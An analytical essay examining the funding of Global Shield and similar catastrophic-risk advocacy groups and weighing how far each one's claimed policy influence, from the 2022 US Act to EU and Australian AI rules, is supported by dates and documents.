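Global Shield's profile on Idealist, a nonprofit jobs site, describes it as the world's first international advocacy organisation devoted to reducing global catastrophic risk. Its founders include Brown, who was an emergency management analyst at the Congressional Research Service before joining FLI, and Sepasspour, who had worked in the Australian prime minister's department. Global Shield first targeted the United States and Australia, whose governments its founders already knew.

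Both men also had ties to the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute. It published Sepasspour's 2023 report on all-hazards policy, and Brown had advised it on government affairs, according to Future of Life Institute's *On the Long-term Importance of Current AI Policy*. The new organisation therefore had a policy framework and someone who knew how to present it to Congress.

Founders Pledge lists the launch of Global Shield among its achievements for 2023. It says its grant filled an urgent funding gap and let the team continue, so the team was already at work by then. Global Shield's Washington office focuses mainly on Congress and federal agencies, while Global Shield Australia concentrates on infrastructure, cyber security and AI. Global Shield has three publicly known sources of funding.

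| Source | Amount | Purpose and timing |
|---|---|---|
| Founders Pledge's catastrophic risks fund and six of its members | $550,000 | To launch the organisation |
| Jaan Tallinn, through the Survival and Flourishing Fund | $424,000 | General support, 2024 |
| Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving | $2.32 million | Two grants over two years, starting with work in the US and Australia |

Longterm Wiki, which compiles data on grants, gives the figure for Tallinn, a technology investor, in *General support of Global Shield*. Open Philanthropy reports the total for its own two grants. Good Ventures, the foundation that supplied most of Open Philanthropy's money, describes only one of them, for $2.17 million, so the other was probably about $150,000. The three funders gave about $3.3 million, 70 per cent of it from Open Philanthropy.

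### What would count as influence

Evidence of advocates' influence has four levels. The lowest is access, meaning officials met the advocates, heard their testimony or accepted their submission. The second is adopted wording, when an advocate's text or distinctive idea appears in a law or official plan. The third is funded action, when a government spends money or staff time on the idea. The highest is lower risk, meaning a catastrophe has become less likely or would kill fewer people. Groups usually report the first two levels, although donors fund them to lower the risk.

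Even when a government adopts wording that advocates proposed, this doesn't prove that they caused the change. Suppose a bill has a 30 per cent chance of passing without a campaign and a 40 per cent chance with one. The campaign's expected effect is a tenth of a law, whether or not the bill passes. If it costs $500,000, ten such campaigns would produce one extra law on average, for $5 million. But outsiders can see only that the bill passed, not how much the campaign changed its chances. If five organisations each spent $500,000 and each claims credit for the law, donors may think they paid $2.5 million for five laws when Congress passed one, perhaps with little help from any of them.

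Credit is even harder to assign when groups share the work. If either of two groups could have persuaded a committee alone, neither made a difference by the usual test, because removing one would have changed nothing. But the bill would have failed if neither had been involved. There is no correct way to divide the credit in such a case, although a donor can still ask what would have happened without its own grant.

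In the largest study of lobbying in Washington, Frank Baumgartner and four colleagues followed 98 issues, drawn from the work of randomly chosen lobbyists, for four years. Policy did not change on about six in ten of them. The side with more money won only slightly more often, partly because both sides usually included rich organisations. Getting any law passed is therefore unusual, and a large budget is poor evidence that a group caused a law to pass.

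Researchers can sometimes measure influence directly. Jonas Hjort and three colleagues told a randomly chosen group of Brazilian mayors about research showing that reminder letters persuade people to pay their taxes. Those mayors' towns were 10 percentage points more likely than others to start sending such letters. The experiment needed hundreds of towns and tested a cheap, uncontroversial policy. There is only one Congress, so no such experiment can test the campaign for the 2022 Act, and anyone judging it has to rely on dates and documents.

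### Who was behind RAND's assessment?

Founders Pledge's *Reduce Global Catastrophic Risks this Giving Season*, an appeal to donors, says that Global Shield "has already driven Congressional action" that led to RAND's assessment, but the dates don't support this.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2022 | Portman and Peters introduce the Senate bill |
| August 2022 | Carson and Rogers publish their article; the Senate committee approves the bill |
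| December 2022 | The Act becomes law and requires an assessment within a year |
| 2023 | Global Shield launches |
| September 2024 | Global Shield holds a policy summit |
| 31 October 2024 | RAND announces its assessment |

Congress had already required the assessment when Global Shield launched. The Honest Broker's *Global Existential Risks* (2024), written two weeks after the assessment came out, also traces it to the 2022 Act.

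Founders Pledge is more careful in its fuller account of the same work, reporting that members of Congress and representatives of FEMA and RAND met at the summit to discuss how to implement the Act, and that RAND published its assessment afterwards. RAND can't have reviewed the research on six hazards in the 60 days or less between the two events, so most of the work must have come before the summit. The summit may still have been useful. The Secretary's report to Congress was nine months overdue, and the summit was a good place to raise the subject because it brought together the officials responsible and the legislators who had asked for the report. It would then have provided access, and perhaps some pressure to finish the report.

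The donor appeal has another mistake. It lists the catastrophic risks fund's priorities as clean-energy organisations, neglected ways to cut carbon emissions and a wider spread of climate work around the world. Someone apparently copied these from a different appeal, which suggests nobody checked the text closely.

According to Founders Pledge, the Department of Homeland Security based its report to Congress on RAND's study. No such report is public. If Founders Pledge is right, the department has met one of its main duties under the Act, and the four committees may have the report. An advocacy group with contacts on those committees could ask them to release it.

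It is much easier to defend the narrower claim that Brown, one of Global Shield's founders, had worked on the 2022 law in earlier jobs. The Future of Life Institute's *2022 Annual Report* (2023) states that FLI helped shape the bill, and lists Brown as a director of policy. CNAS also names Brown as president of the Action Fund whose lobbyists worked on both versions. Other groups supported the bill too, including the Federation of American Scientists, which praised it in *A Step Forward in Mitigating Existential Threats*.

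None of these documents shows who wrote which words. The lobbying record gives no dates or sums, and it identifies the bills by numbers assigned on introduction, after they had been drafted. ProPublica's record for FLI doesn't include the Act. This need not contradict FLI's claim, since the record covers one lobbying arrangement and an organisation can advise legislators in other ways. American tax law limits how much a charity may lobby, which is a common reason for setting up a separate action fund.

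FLI's annual report describes provisions on an interagency committee and continuity plans that Congress removed before passing the Act, so the report is better evidence that FLI influenced the June 2022 bill than that it influenced the law. FLI spent $4.4 million that year, 5 per cent of it ($220,000) on staff working on American advocacy. That money was well spent if it made even a modest difference to the Act, but the documents don't show how much difference it made.

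### The continuity review and the Defense Production Act

Founders Pledge also credits Global Shield with working with Congress to mandate a new review of continuity-of-operations plans. Founders Pledge does not name a law, section or date, so readers cannot check the claim from its account. President Trump ordered a review of continuity policy in March 2025, but he did so by executive order, not through an act of Congress.

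The idea is also older than Global Shield. The June 2022 bill included a report on continuity plans, and Carson and Rogers called such planning the "last line of defense" when they urged Congress to pass the bill. If Brown and others kept asking for the review after Congress dropped it, and eventually got it, that would be a good example of what a permanent advocacy group can do that a temporary campaign can't. Global Shield or Founders Pledge could confirm whether this happened by naming the provision and publishing the text they proposed.

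There is better evidence on the Defense Production Act. H.R. 7688 overlaps with several proposals that Brown made to a Senate committee, including a revived executive reserve. Probably few other people were asking for that, so its inclusion is stronger evidence of Brown's influence than a vote to renew the Act. But the bill apparently omits Brown's proposal on voluntary agreements, and a partial match would be expected if legislators had listened to several people. The bill also came from the House, whereas Brown had spoken to the Senate.

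### How other groups compare

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London works mainly through reports and direct advice to officials. Its report *Future Proof*, published in June 2021, recommended that the British government appoint a chief risk officer. In December 2022 the government used its resilience framework to create the post of Head of Resilience in the Cabinet Office. The centre could reasonably claim some credit, since the new post resembles the one it had proposed 18 months earlier.

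But a House of Lords committee had also recommended a chief risk officer, in December 2021, and the government was under heavy pressure over Covid-19. The new post was also weaker, because the Head of Resilience mainly promotes good practice and sets guidance, while a chief risk officer would have been expected to challenge ministers and departments. The centre's criticism of the pandemic scenario would be a better test of its influence, because it concerned specific figures for hospital treatment and deaths. If a later edition adopted noticeably higher figures and the government published its reasons, outsiders could see whether the criticism had influenced the change.

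Good Ancestors, an Australian charity, works on AI, biosecurity and disaster preparedness. It relies more than Global Shield Australia does on public campaigning, such as the open letters from experts it organises under the name Australians for AI Safety. One of its main requests was an Australian AI safety institute, which the government announced in November 2025. An institute with staff and a budget is further up the scale than a strategy document. However, Australia had already endorsed international cooperation between such institutes at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and Britain, the United States and Japan had set up their own. The campaign may have brought the decision forward or made it harder to drop.

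Riesgos Catastróficos Globales works in Spanish, and its early plans for AI relied on Spain's upcoming role as a testing ground for the European Union's AI rules. *Introducing the new Riesgos Catastroficos Globales team* explains that the team hoped to advise the Spanish secretariat responsible for AI, because methods tried in Spain might spread to the rest of Europe. This was a sensible choice for a small group, but the plan is not evidence that the team influenced officials.

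FLI's work on the same European rules is better documented. In August 2021 it sent the European Commission recommendations on general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do many different tasks. The Slovenian presidency of the EU's council of governments then proposed to exempt such systems. In March 2022 FLI's president, Max Tegmark, asked the European Parliament to cover them, and in May the French presidency proposed requirements for their developers. The final law of 2024 includes such requirements. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so it can't explain the change in May. FLI calls its role "instrumental", but Jones reports broad agreement among the experts at the March hearing, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, so the French may have listened to many others besides FLI.

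| Case | Best public evidence | Level reached |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 Act: FLI and the Action Fund | Lobbying record, FLI's own account and the law | Adopted wording, but unclear whose |
| RAND's assessment: Global Shield | Summit in September 2024 | Access |
| Continuity review: Global Shield | A funder's claim, without a law or date | Unverified |
| Defense Production Act: Global Shield | Testimony, then similar provisions in a House bill | Access; possibly wording in a bill |
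| Infrastructure law: Global Shield Australia | Two submissions | Access |
| Head of Resilience: Centre for Long-Term Resilience | A similar proposal 18 months earlier | A weaker version of the idea |
| AI safety institute: Good Ancestors | Public campaign before the decision | Funded action, with shared credit |
| AI rules in Spain: Riesgos Catastróficos Globales | A stated plan | None shown |
| European AI rules: FLI | Submission, hearing and later text | Adopted wording, with many contributors |

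No case reaches the top of the scale, partly because these laws and institutions are young, and because the events they address are so rare that a decade without one is almost no evidence of whether they work. But a government doesn't have to wait for a catastrophe to measure days of stored fuel, tonnes of grain or the number of hospitals that have practised without electricity. An advocacy group could adopt such figures as targets, as Sentinel Bio has already done for DNA screening, where the measurements are easier.

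### Who pays for the advocates

Global Shield gets 70 per cent of its known funding from Open Philanthropy, so it has to care what Open Philanthropy thinks. Longterm Wiki dates this support to February 2025. If the two years of funding began then, the money will run out in early 2027. Global Shield works on all hazards, but Open Philanthropy placed the grants under its AI and biosecurity programmes, so specialists in those subjects may decide whether to renew them. That gives Global Shield a reason to put AI and pandemics ahead of volcanoes. Its Australian submissions give AI a lot of attention, but that could equally be because AI is changing so fast.

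Founders Pledge, the other early funder, has stopped funding Global Shield, at least for a time. Its *GCR Fund Impact Report* (2025) lists ten grantees for that year, most of them running or planning diplomatic dialogues, and Global Shield is not among them. The fund had about $7.5 million available in December 2025, so a shortage of money was probably not the reason. It may have regarded the $550,000 as a one-off grant to get the organisation started. *Announcing the Founders Pledge Global Catastrophic Risks Fund* acknowledges that some grantees prefer several donors, and that a diverse group of supporters is a useful public signal about an organisation.

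The field is also small, and the same names recur. Tallinn, who gave money to Global Shield, sits on FLI's board. In 2022 FLI recommended a $1 million grant to the University of Cambridge for CSER. CSER later helped write the UN-linked report on escalating hazards. These ties are not improper, and people who care about a neglected subject naturally work together. But a minister's adviser who reads a university report, a think tank's framework and an advocate's submission may take them for three independent opinions, even though the writers share funders and colleagues.

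Donors can also buy attention that other citizens don't get. In an experiment published in 2016, Joshua Kalla and David Broockman had a political group ask 191 congressional offices for meetings. Senior officials were three to four times as likely to meet the attendees when their offices were told that they were donors. Disclosure at least lets voters see who is paying. Global Shield's main funders publish their grants, but Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* criticises political groups on the same side of the AI debate for hiding some of their donors. It argues that people who want AI companies to accept public scrutiny should accept it for campaign money too.

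The sums in that debate are far larger. Public First Action, which Carson co-founded with Chris Stewart, another former member of Congress, says it has raised $80 million to support AI safeguards (Axios, *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026). That is about 24 times the known grants to Global Shield. Carson wants to reassure politicians that they won't stand alone if they back safeguards, and a donor quoted by Transformer wanted to counteract the AI industry's political spending. These aims are a fair reply to the charge of buying influence, since industry would otherwise face little organised opposition. They are a weaker defence of secrecy, because voters have as much interest in knowing who funds one side as the other.

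Advocates for all-hazards policy have a different defence, because the people with most to lose from a global famine include children, future generations and poor farmers abroad, who cannot hire a former Senate aide. Companies that sell to the government under the Defense Production Act do hire such aides. Without donors, hardly anyone would argue for stored food. This justifies having such advocates, but it doesn't make them representative. Farmers in the Niger delta did not choose Global Shield and cannot dismiss its directors, and an organisation in Washington may sincerely misjudge what those farmers would want.

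If advocates published more, it would be easier to hold them accountable and to judge their influence on policy. Once a bill has passed or failed, they could release the text they gave legislators, with dates and a list of the offices they met. They may object that politicians like to present bills as their own and will stop taking meetings if every draft becomes public. Waiting two years to publish would address most of that concern and still let donors see what they had paid for before deciding on the grant after next.
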